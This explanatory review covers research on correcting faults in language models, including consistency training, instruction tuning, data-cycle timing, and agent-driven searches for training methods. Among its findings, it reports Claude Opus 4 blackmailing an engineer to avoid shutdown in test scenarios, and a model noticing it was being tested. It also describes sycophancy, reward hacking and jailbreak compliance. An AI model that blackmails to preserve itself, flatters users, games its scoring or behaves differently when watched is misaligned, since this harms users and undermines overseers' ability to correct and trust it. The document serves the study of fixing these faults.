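Irpan and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of Google's open Gemma models and on the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the models on three sets of questions and tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The first pair of columns shows the percentage of cases in which the model avoided the wrong answer a user suggested. The second pair shows its percentage accuracy on the exam without suggestions.

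| Model | Avoids the suggestion, before | After | MMLU, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 89.1 |

All five models improved, with little loss of accuracy. But Gemma 3 27B still gave the suggested wrong answer about one time in five, and Gemini, which made the fewest such errors to begin with, lost less than a quarter of them. The source of the training responses also mattered, because responses saved from an older model can become outdated. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on saved answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, its exam accuracy fell to 66.4 per cent and it resisted suggestions less well than before.

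The side effects were larger when Irpan and colleagues used the method against jailbreaks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Gemini's rate of compliance fell from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. On two sets of harmless requests that only look harmful, the share it answered fell from 89.5 to 77.9 per cent and from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent. These two sets contain only 86 and 105 requests. All were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer needless refusals. The researchers also left out the harmless examples that developers normally mix in, to compare methods in isolation, and they expect adding them would help.

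They tested a second version, activation consistency training, which trains the network's internal activations on the cued prompt to match those on the plain one, over the text shared at the end of both prompts. It does not use the model's answers. It worked about as well as the first version against sycophancy but much less well against jailbreaks, where Gemini still complied with 52.2 per cent of the disguised requests.

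### When the plain answer is already bad

Consistency training copies whatever the model does on the plain prompt. If the model invents a dose of colistin when a nurse asks plainly, the training will teach it to invent one however she asks.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this danger at the UK AI Security Institute by deliberately giving open models a fault, then applying seven kinds of consistency training. To produce flattery, they trained models on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models still learned to confirm wrong answers too, such as a user's claim that the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 is 14, when it is 7.

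Chua's method then raised the average rate of sycophancy by 10 percentage points, and activation consistency training raised it by 18.8. The first result is weak on its own, because the rate fell in 7 of 20 runs and the average increase could be due to chance. With activation training, the rate fell in only 2 of 20. Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan's results to how the models behaved before training. Irpan's models mostly gave sound answers to plain questions, while these models often gave sycophantic answers even without a cue, full of stock validation and praise.

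Two of their other findings limit the objection. Across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base versions of Llama, Meta's open model, but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions, which are closer to what companies deploy. The same training also greatly reduced reward hacking, a different implanted fault in which a model games the way it is scored. With Chua's method, the rate fell by 48.5 points. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is one coherent habit, whereas reward hacking consists of many brittle tricks.

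The method needs no labelled answers, but it still depends on somebody's judgement. Irpan and colleagues accept that it could make a model consistently unsafe. In the jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by training only on prompts where the model's plain response was already safe. A developer has to design that filter, which works only for faults the developer can recognise in the plain response.

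Gupta and colleagues found a different problem in models with no implanted fault. They compared four forms of consistency training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and gave hints on questions that the models got wrong unaided. Before training, the models followed more than half of the hints, whether these named the right answer or another wrong one. After training, both kinds of hint influenced the models less, by about the same amount. The models had learned to discount hints in general, but had not become better at telling right hints from wrong ones. In the example of the disputed sum, the accountant who is right would find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

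Gupta and colleagues tried a version of Chua's method that used the correct answers as training targets, so that the model learned to follow a hint when it was right. The model kept more of its tendency to follow good hints, but it also followed more bad ones.

The effect also depended on the hint's position. In training, the hint came before the question. When it came at the very end of the prompt, Chua's method removed little of its influence on Gemma and increased it on Llama. Training with hints in four different positions made the correction work at the end of the prompt on both models, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start. This may help explain why Chua and colleagues, who had varied the position, saw good transfer to "Are you sure?", where the pressure comes last. Gupta and colleagues tested only small models that answered with a single letter, so the exact pattern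 may not hold elsewhere.

Some of the weakness may come from SFT and not from the idea of consistency. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model under training answer the cued prompt itself, while a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt assesses each token. The training signal for a token is

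log *p*(token | cued prompt) − log *p*₀(token | plain prompt)

where *p* comes from the model under training, *p*₀ from the frozen copy, and both also see the tokens written so far. Training reduces the average of this difference, and so discourages whatever the model would not have written without the cue. Like DAgger, the method corrects the learner in situations that the learner itself has produced.

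Across three models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell from 15.4 per cent to 11.2 per cent with SFT and to 8.1 per cent with the on-policy version. SFT also lowered the scores of one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, by 15 to 35 points on three general tests, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original. Irpan's models showed no such loss. One possible reason is that Han's models wrote out their reasoning before answering, whereas Irpan and colleagues turned Gemini's reasoning off.

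Han and colleagues also tested the corrected models harder by training an attacker against each one. They report in the abstract that SFT stopped 87 per cent of these attacks on average, but in the results section they report that only about 5 per cent got through. The on-policy version stopped around 99 per cent, so it did better either way, but it is unclear by how much.

### Style or substance

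*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. The evidence was a capable assistant tuned on only about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. If instruction tuning changes little more than style and format, it can correct only faults of that kind.

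Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, examined token by token what tuning had changed. They gave the base model a tuned model's response up to each point and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. If the base model would have chosen the same token, tuning had not changed the choice at that point.

The answer depended on how Ghosh and colleagues tuned the model. With LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original parameters alone and training a small set of additional ones, the tuned model differed from the base model mostly in the first 5 per cent of each sentence. Even 326 times as many examples barely improved the responses. When they trained all the parameters, the differences ran through the whole response and factual accuracy fell. The wrong words often came from training examples on similar subjects, a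 kind of spillover that Ren and Sutherland suspected. The hypothesis therefore describes LoRA fairly well, but training all the parameters does change the content, often for the worse. Ghosh and colleagues left safety prompts out of their tests, so their results concern knowledge and skill more than conduct.

Later work on conduct supports part of the hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues studied a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These particular heads carry a hint to the answer and already exist after pre-training. Resetting them in the corrected models to their values without the hint removed between 60 and 91 per cent of the remaining errors, against at most 12 per cent for randomly chosen heads, so training had weakened an existing mechanism without removing it. Irpan and colleagues cite a similar idea from 2024 about refusals,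 that a jailbreak becomes much easier once it gets the model past the first few tokens of its response.

Other results fit the hypothesis poorly. Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the corrected model into the original, one block of layers at a time. On Gemma, copying the layers before these heads transferred most of the correction, which suggests that training had changed how the model processed the prompt and not only its opening words. Han and colleagues trained models to volunteer safety warnings, for example that a toddler can choke on whole cherry tomatoes. They put the relevant fact in the instructions for the frozen copy but not in those for the model being trained. On areas of safety absent from the training data, two of the three models gave more of the relevant warnings after this training than after SFT. A warning about choking is part of an answer's content, although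 the models could probably have produced it before training and had just left it out.

Examples seem mostly to select among things a model can already do. This is enough for many corrections, since the model that gave in to the accountant had worked out the right sum beforehand.

Examples can mislead a model when the correction requires knowledge it lacks. Suppose a pharmacist supplies the true colistin doses and the developer trains the model on those instead of on admissions of ignorance. The model may memorise these doses, but it also learns to answer dose questions with a confident number, and for the next drug it may repeat a number from the examples. On medical questions, Ghosh and colleagues found that a model lightly tuned on 1,000 general examples outperformed one with all its parameters trained on 52,000 medical examples. ChatGPT had written the medical examples, so poor data may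 explain part of the difference.

Consistency training cannot supply the missing knowledge either. It needs a prompt on which the model already behaves well, and both Irpan's and Han's groups say that their methods do not add new abilities or knowledge. The developer can train the model further on medical texts, or give it a reference work to consult, in which case the examples only need to teach it to look up the dose. Even to say "I don't know" honestly, the model must distinguish the doses it knows from those it does not. Otherwise it will also say this about doses it knows, such as the one for paracetamol.

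## Why new training data arrive slowly

A correction does nothing for users until a developer has found the fault, trained the model on suitable examples and released the result. The time this takes is the length of the data update cycle, *T* in the inequality *vT* < *r*. It is a sum of eight shorter times:

*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(specify) + *t*(prompts) + *t*(write) + *t*(review) + *t*(train) + *t*(evaluate) + *t*(release)

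Writing responses is the stage that sets training on demonstrations apart. If it takes up most of the total time, Pathak and Kumar are right to blame supervised instruction tuning for the slow cycle, but if it takes up little, switching to another method would barely shorten the wait.

### What each stage involves

The table follows the correction of the model that invents doses of colistin.

| Stage | What can make it long | Whose judgement it needs |
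| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the fault | A nurse who receives a plausible dose has no reason to complain | A pharmacist who can tell that the dose is invented |
| Specify the right behaviour | Pharmacists, lawyers and product staff disagree on whether the model should decline, give a range or cite a reference work | All of them |
| Gather prompts | The prompts have to bring out the fault and cover many drugs and ways of asking | Someone who knows what users ask |
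| Write responses | Few people know enough, and each response takes minutes | Experts, or a model under their direction |
| Review them | A second expert reads every response, or a sample | Experts |
| Train | Computing time, and repeats with other learning rates | Hardly anyone's |
| Evaluate | Tests on new wordings, tasks, subjects and settings, and on retention | People who choose the tests and read the doubtful answers |
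| Release | Approval, and the wait for the next scheduled model | Managers |

It is easy to underestimate how long it takes to specify what a good response is. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared training data from people and from models. To check their automated judge, two of the researchers independently chose the better response in 50 pairs of conversational answers and 50 pairs of summaries, using the same instructions. They agreed on 80 per cent of the answers but only 60 per cent of the summaries. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the summaries scored 0.21. If two people who worked on the study disagree this often, a hundred hired writers with a page of guidelines will probably produce demonstrations that contradict one another. The developer then has to rewrite the guidelines and replace some of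 the responses.

The sum assumes that every stage succeeds the first time. Suppose instead that a batch passes evaluation with probability *q*, and that a failure sends the developer back to the specification. The number of rounds then averages 1/*q*, and the cycle takes

*T* = *t*(detect) + *t*(release) + (the other six times) / *q*

With *q* at one third, the six middle stages count three times. This somewhat overestimates the time needed, because a second round can reuse much of the first, and reviewers can start reading while the writers are still writing. But the calculation shows how a vague specification can add more delay than slow writers do.

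### The training run is often the short part

*Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (2026), a study of models that navigate through space, puts all the training of its navigation model at about 45 hours on a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. With eight A100s, the training would take less than six hours. Checking 500 of the training annotations by hand took about 10 person-hours.

Those 500 were only a sample of the annotations, which came from roughly 100,000 requests to a commercial model. At the same rate of a little over a minute each, people would have needed about 2,000 hours to check one output per request. Anyone developing a correction must likewise choose between checking a small sample and waiting for reviewers to check all the data.

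Corrections usually need even less training than this. For their jailbreak corrections, Irpan and colleagues made one pass over at most 1,330 examples for each learning rate they tried. Training takes a long time when the developer adds the examples to the full post-training of the next model, because the correction then has to wait for a run that serves many other purposes.

### What hand-made data used to take

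The best record of the labour behind an instruction-tuning dataset is in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021). Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues assembled Natural Instructions, a collection of 61 language tasks with 193,000 examples. They took instructions that other researchers had written for crowdworkers, along with the crowdworkers' answers, and converted both to a common format. They also estimated the time for each task.

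| Step | Time per task |
| --- | --- |
| Find a dataset and contact its authors | 20–30 minutes |
| Read the crowdworkers' template and understand the task | 10–15 minutes |
| Copy its content into the common format | 30–45 minutes |
| Make the instructions clear and remove errors and repetition | 2–3 hours |
| Add negative examples and missing explanations | 1–2 hours |
| Extract the inputs and outputs from the raw data | 0.5–24 hours |
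| Inspect the result | 0.25–2 hours |
| Total as stated | 6–34 hours |

The rows add up to between 4.75 and 32.5 hours, slightly less than the stated total of 6 to 34 hours per task. At the stated total, 61 tasks would take between 366 and 2,074 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need between nine weeks and a year, though the upper end assumes every task was as difficult as the hardest one.

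Mishra and colleagues call extracting inputs and outputs the main bottleneck, and that step mostly involves handling inconsistent file formats. The steps that require judging what makes a good instruction or example (clarifying, adding examples and inspecting) take between 3.25 and 7 hours a task, or roughly 200 to 430 hours for the whole collection. Annotators also sent each task back to the original dataset's creators for comments, three times on average, and the table does not count the days spent waiting for replies.

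In *MMInstruct*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2024) estimated that writing their 973,000 instructions about images by hand would have cost $817,320, or $0.84 each. They instead had models write most of the text and people correct it, which lowered the estimate to $128,304, about a sixth as much. At the rates they list for model-written text, $0.00885 for each of 161,000 image descriptions and $0.0004 for each instruction, the writing accounts for about $1,800 of that. Almost all of the rest presumably paid for people to collect and correct material.

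Both records describe general skills in 2021 and 2024, and correcting one fault needs far fewer examples. They also count labour or money, which can be a poor guide to elapsed time. *Learning What Matters* (2025) calls annotation the dominant bottleneck in training models on images and text, and estimates that people would need 1,902 hours to annotate a set of about 665,000 examples, at 10.3 seconds each. That is about a year's work for one person, but a hundred people could finish it in about two and a half working days.

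### Expert-written data in 2025 and 2026

Measurements of how long experts take to write and check data are scarce, but *LexPilot* (2026), a test of how well models advise laypeople on Chinese civil law, reports some. Sixteen undergraduates each drafted 50 requests for legal advice in an average of five hours, or six minutes per request. Two experts with master's degrees in law then each spent 15 hours reading all 800 and deciding whether each request contained the facts a lawyer would need, or just over a minute per request. The experts also spent seven hours each drafting 72 example requests, which is about 12 minutes per request if they split the drafting, or six if each wrote the full set.

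If pharmacists could write demonstrations at the experts' pace, 1,000 of them would take 100 to 200 hours, or two to three days for ten pharmacists. Having two reviewers check each demonstration would add about 40 hours, or half a day for the same ten people. This pace is probably optimistic, because the lawyers were writing clients' questions rather than lawyers' answers. But even if each careful answer took an hour, the ten pharmacists would finish in under three weeks.

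Finding the ten may take longer. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares groups of people who labelled opinions in text. Crowdworkers completed each study within two days, at a cost of about £828. Students, who worked for course credit, took several weeks. Experts needed only several hours, but they were refining existing labels, and the paper warns that having experts annotate large datasets from scratch would be expensive and difficult because few are available. These groups labelled text rather than writing it, but the gap between two days and several weeks suggests that speed depends heavily on the arrangement with the annotators.

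Developers have responded to this scarcity by spending heavily on data. According to *Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, investors and insiders roughly estimated that AI companies were spending over $10 billion a year on training data, with about five companies accounting for most of it. The article attributes most of the recent improvements in AI to training techniques that use smaller datasets, which experts in fields such as programming and finance make to order. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor, a San Francisco company whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pays around 30,000 lawyers, doctors, cooks and other professionals by the hour to train models. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, the blogger ddkang estimates that high-quality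 human data for post-training costs more than the additional computing it requires.

The cost of writing training data depends on pay as well as time, so a high cost does not show that writing is slow. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write models' training text from scratch. Assuming 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, it arrives at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the models. Most of that text is for pre-training, which nobody would rewrite to correct a fault. At the same typing speed, a thousand responses of 200 words take 111 hours to type, whatever the writers are paid. They cost about $430 at $3.85 an hour, $5,600 at $50 an hour (the top of the paper's range for annotators' pay) and $111,000 at the $1,000 an hour that some professionals earn, a more than 250-fold difference.

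Banerjee and colleagues say in their introduction that human annotation lengthens the development cycle, but they go on to measure its cost in money. They estimate that a human preference label, a record of which of two responses a person preferred, costs about $1.30, based on crowdworker costs in a 2022 project. An equivalent label from a model cost them one or two cents.

One of their results suggests that a developer who tries to shorten the wait by training on only the first few hundred examples may make a capable model worse. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open base model, on human-labelled summaries, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred summaries and then preference tuning. An automated judge compared the model's summaries with reference summaries. The model won 41 per cent of these comparisons before training but only 20 per cent after 230 examples, and it needed about 6,000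 examples to recover. The two other models they tested, which could barely summarise before training, did not get worse in this way.

### How a finished dataset ages

A developer can reuse a dataset on the next model, which would spread the wait for new data over several releases, but Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a dataset goes stale.

*Specification staleness* occurs when the developer's guidelines change. Suppose the hospital decides that the model should look up colistin in the hospital's list of approved doses instead of declining to answer. Every old demonstration of declining now trains the model to break the new rule. Nothing in the file marks these examples as outdated, so someone has to reread the collection after each policy change, which takes longer as the collection grows. The guidelines can also change while writers are producing the demonstrations. If the guidelines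 change once a year and a dataset takes five months to make, it will be up to date for only seven months.

*Capability staleness* arises when the responses come from an older, weaker model. The new model then learns to imitate worse answers than it could have given itself. Responses from human experts can presumably become stale in the same way once a model writes better answers than the experts do.

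The evidence for capability staleness is mixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's saved answers did damage in the sycophancy experiments, which supports it, but those answers also predated the developer's current guidelines, so the two kinds of staleness are hard to separate there. In the jailbreak experiments, the old answers came from models only one generation older. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained on answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The old answers sometimes worked better than fresh ones and sometimes worse. After training on them, Gemini responded to significantly more requests in one set that looked dangerous but were harmless. On a general knowledge exam, however, models trained on old answers consistently scored lower than models trained on their own.

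Irpan and colleagues suspect that 2.0 Flash was not outdated enough to do much harm. If so, a dataset may remain usable after one change of model but not after several. They offer an argument about specification staleness but no separate experiment. The argument is hard to dispute, because a model trained to imitate an outdated answer will tend to give it.

### From Claude 4 to Claude Opus 4.5

One whole cycle can be dated from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment, which means harmful acts by a model working as an agent, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude 4, released in May 2025, was the first family of models that Anthropic assessed for alignment during training, and Kutasov and colleagues say that the fault surfaced in that assessment. In the test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 per cent of the time.

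Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first model to get a perfect score on this test. It was released on 15 October 2025, nearly five months after Claude 4. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, six months after Claude 4, got the same score.

Opus 4.5 is the safer end point because Haiku 4.5 and the slightly older Sonnet 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test, so their scores may reflect a local correction. Anthropic also chose not to report full results in its *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. In a passage that Willison quotes on his blog, the company explained that the model's output often mentioned that it was being tested, and that its behaviour might not represent what it would do in a real situation. A perfect score also does not mean that Anthropic had fixed the wider fault. A later post on its Alignment Science Blog describes concerning behaviour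 by models in new simulated workplaces.

The data work that followed the release of Claude 4 took at most five or six months, and probably much less. Much of that period went on research, because Kutasov and colleagues did not know at first what was causing the failures. The rewards used in training might have encouraged them, the behaviour might have been a side effect of training for other skills, or the safety training might have left a gap. They had to test these explanations before they knew what kind of examples to make, and then they tried many variants of the datasets. The release date also depended on everything else that went into the new models, so finished examples may have gone unused for months. The assessment had found the fault before Claude 4 came out, however, so the full cycle from detecting the fault to releasing the new models took somewhat longer than five or six months.

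Kutasov and colleagues describe the process, which has since become standard at Anthropic, in four steps:

1. Form a hypothesis about the root cause.
2. Run experiments to test it.
3. Try out solutions until one also works on a held-out evaluation.
4. Apply the solution to a large training run and watch for both the expected improvement and unexpected side effects.

In the third step, Claude models wrote most of the examples. The cycle still took months, so slow human writers cannot be the main reason for the delay. This case involves only one company and one rather deep fault. A developer who already knows the cause of a fault, such as a wrong answer about a new law, could skip most of the research.

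### How much of the wait is due to instruction tuning

With reinforcement learning, the developer would still have to find the fault, agree on the right behaviour, gather prompts, evaluate the model and release it. Nobody would have to write responses, but no simple program can score whether declining to give a dose was wise or unhelpful. The developer would therefore have to either pay people to compare answers or write rules for another model to apply, and then check that the scores match the specification. According to ddkang, reinforcement learning needs verifiable answers as well as high-quality data.

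The scoring can also go out of date. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they used the reward model from their RL training to pick good responses for SFT than when they used a language model to filter out bad ones. They think the reward model, much like Claude itself, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations. A developer whose reward model is out of date has to collect new comparisons before RL can teach the right behaviour, which causes the same kind of delay as writing new demonstrations.

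SFT even shortened Anthropic's search. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments with SFT because it was easier to iterate with than RL. They saw similar effects when they used the same sets of prompts in RL with suitable rewards.

Pathak and Kumar are right that months can pass between a fault and its correction, but little of that delay is specific to instruction tuning. Writing the examples is most likely to take up most of the time when only a few people know the right answer, such as the correct dose of colistin for a newborn with kidney failure. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove that bottleneck, because someone still has to know the dose before training can reward a correct answer.

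## How far the data cycle can be shortened

If experts take too long to write demonstrations, a language model can write them instead. Claude models wrote most of the examples for Anthropic's blackmail correction, for instance. But writing is only one of the eight stages, so the time saved depends on how long the others take. Developers can also mitigate some faults within hours, without new examples.

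### How a model writes training data

Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, built an early large collection of machine-written examples in four steps:

1. Show a model three example tasks and have it write a fourth.
2. Discard incomplete tasks, duplicates and copies of the examples.
3. Have the model answer the tasks that remain.
4. Have it reword the instructions, to vary the format.

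Unnatural Instructions had a model write tasks with some randomness in its word choice, for variety. When the model wrote answers, it always took its most probable next word, for accuracy. This produced 68,478 examples, and rewording the tasks expanded the set to 240,670. Humans contributed 15 seed examples, which took about an hour. Each task in Natural Instructions had taken Mishra and colleagues 6 to 34 hours.

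At 2022 prices, generating an example cost about two cents, while human annotation cost at least 50 cents. *Dynosaur* (2023) had a model write instructions for published datasets, so the collection could grow whenever a new dataset appeared.

The cheap data contained many errors. Honovich and colleagues checked 200 of their examples by hand and found only 113 correct. Nine had incomprehensible instructions, 35 had an input that did not fit the task, and 43 had a wrong answer. Models trained on the collection still did about as well as models trained on a hand-made one, so noisy data can teach a model to follow instructions in general. Errors matter more when the data is meant to correct specific facts. At the same rate of wrong answers, a set of 1,000 dose questions would train the model on 215 wrong doses. Today's models make fewer mistakes than the 2022 model behind these figures, but a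 model that invents doses of colistin still cannot write demonstrations that contain the right dose, only ones where the answer is "I don't know".

Someone who knows the subject therefore has to check the examples. One task in the collection asked for a capital city on two continents, and the model answered "Istanbul, Turkey". Honovich and colleagues marked the example as incorrect because its input had the wrong format, but defended the answer as informative, since Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia, even though the capital of Turkey is Ankara.

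Another risk is that a model working from a few seeds may produce only variations on them. Honovich and colleagues, however, found that their instructions were more varied than those in a larger, hand-made successor to Natural Instructions. They note that crowdworkers also tend to fall back on predictable patterns.

Fixed templates may be a bigger problem. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) trained a model on sycophancy examples that Wei and colleagues generated with a program, and the model became more sycophantic. They conclude that their own data are more comprehensive, but they chose training settings to suit those data, which put Wei's at a disadvantage.

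### From one bad answer to a corrected model

Zhang and colleagues' system, also called A3, automates several stages of the cycle, starting from a single example of bad behaviour. An agent guesses which feature of the prompt caused the fault, generates prompts to test the guess, and uses the results to make the next guess. For each guess, it collects 20 prompts meant to bring out the fault and 20 harmless counterparts. After ten rounds of five or six guesses each, it has about 2,200 prompts. In the sycophancy experiment, the harmless counterparts included conversations where the user correctly pointed out the model's mistake.

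A second agent then runs SFT repeatedly, adjusting the learning rate and the mix of examples after each run. Trained this way, Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, failed on 5.3 per cent of sycophancy prompts of types that the agent had kept out of training. It resisted correct users in only 1.1 per cent of cases.

Its score on a sycophancy test by other researchers fell from 68 to 42 per cent (lower is better). The two tests measure different things, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the much weaker result on the outside test is a reason for caution when one system writes both the training examples and the test.

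The recipe also did not transfer to another model. With the settings that suited Qwen, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge exam fell from 46 to 12 per cent. The agent prevented this drop by devoting 85 per cent of the training to ordinary examples, but then the rate of sycophantic failures fell by only just over two points. Reusing a dataset on the next model may therefore avoid the work of writing new examples but still require a new search for settings.

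### Agents that search for the method too

Chen and colleagues let AI agents choose the training method as well as the data. They worked on ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same loop:

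1. Read earlier research and the other agents' results.
2. Describe a method in a short paper, before seeing how well it works.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, which rejects methods that use test data or copy a stronger model.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. Get scores from a separate evaluator and post them for the other agents.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the remaining gap that training had closed:

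(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that resisted pressure 60 per cent of the time before training and 80 per cent after would have closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not make up for a failure on one benchmark with a large gain on another.

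Each search scored around 150 methods. Five agents working for 48 hours use 240 agent-hours, so each attempt took at most about 1.6 agent-hours. At $4 per agent-hour, a search cost up to $960, plus the cost of the graphics processors.

Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked, reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. These benchmarks differ in how much they show about transfer. The held-out test for power seeking used unseen text-adventure games from the same collection, while the test for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes, switched to agents with tools.

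Chen and colleagues also ran an audit in which a Claude model improvises conversations to provoke a given fault and scores the worst behaviour in each. The corrected models did better for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The evaluator accepted these methods because its samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The abstract's phrase "largely preserving general capability" is therefore generous.

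### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, to propose corrections for seven of the faults. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every fault, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers submitted a method without seeing any results, while the agents reported the best of about 150 attempts, which also favours lucky scores. An idea scored zero unless it improved every benchmark without damaging the model's abilities, and the researchers could not revise theirs. For three of the seven faults, every human idea scored zero.

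The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85 per cent with a human average of 20 per cent, but says that the agents' best method performed only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Both methods used a similar form of consistency training. The study is therefore better evidence that fast trial and error is useful than that the agents had better ideas. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their final performance.

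### One benchmark is not enough

When Chen and colleagues scored agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap. It closed 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on a third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each optimised on a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but the average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero.

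A developer who has just noticed a fault may have one test for it or none. Chen and colleagues could use public benchmarks, but they still read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark before accepting it. For five benchmarks, that is 250 items, or about four hours at a minute each. Building a new benchmark takes much longer, and someone has to decide what counts as a good answer. The public tests of whether models conceal uncertainty might help with the colistin problem, but a pharmacist would still have to judge the answers about newborns. So as training and writing get faster, more of the delay comes from deciding what the model should do and testing whether it does it.

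### How much of the gain came from supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning was the main training method in 56 per cent of the agents' 1,601 proposals. Another 28 per cent used preference optimisation, such as DPO, and 14 per cent used self-distillation, which trains a model to match the outputs of a copy of itself. The 30-minute limit made reinforcement learning rare.

The best method depended on the fault:

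- **Deception:** The winner used SFT on the model's own answers.
- **Sycophancy:** The winner used self-distillation.
- **Power seeking:** 95 per cent of proposals used preference optimisation.
- **Jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty:** The agents began with SFT and switched to preference optimisation once it performed better.

The winning method against deception shows what careful demonstrations can do. It trained the model to correct a false statement in a text it was continuing, for instance about a country's capital, and to carry on as normal when the statement was true. Because the paired texts differed only in whether the statement was true, the model could not succeed by objecting to everything. This addresses the problem that Gupta and colleagues found, where models learned to discount good and bad hints alike. The method used about 2,000 to 2,600 examples and closed 82 per cent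 of the gap.

SFT did much worse against sycophancy. Chen and colleagues repeated that search under different restrictions, using a model with 2 billion parameters. The table shows the share of the gap closed overall and on two of the benchmarks. One measures flattery in feedback on texts, and the other uses posts from people asking whether they behaved badly.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback | Personal conduct |
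| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on public data, unaltered | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on any data, including the model's own answers | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| SFT plus self-distillation | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

SFT reduced flattery in feedback but barely changed the answers about personal conduct, so its overall score, a geometric mean, was very low. Self-distillation gives the model more information at each position because the target includes the copy's probabilities for every token, not just one demonstrated token.

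Each row comes from a single search, and Chen and colleagues did not run the held-out tests on these models. Still, the result suggests that being able to write any examples may not be enough if the training method cannot use them well.

Writing more examples did not help much either, since the size of the training set had almost no relation to the score for seven of the ten faults. Typical sets ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination, which is few enough for people to read.

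### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

In the most direct test of a shorter data cycle, Chen and colleagues gave a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some supervised alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally uses. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

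In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an audit covering all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72 per cent.

Sixty hours is much shorter than the months Anthropic needed to correct blackmail, but the audit already existed, so nobody had to discover the fault or work out how to measure it. Sonnet 5 also used this audit to choose among its attempts, so the 65 per cent figure somewhat overstates the result. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that procedure presumably serves many purposes that the audit does not measure.

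It is also unclear whether the gains from such corrections would survive extensive RL on other tasks, which a developer might well run afterwards. Chen and colleagues did not test this. Faults that appear only after an agent has worked for days would also slow the search, because each attempt would take far longer to evaluate.

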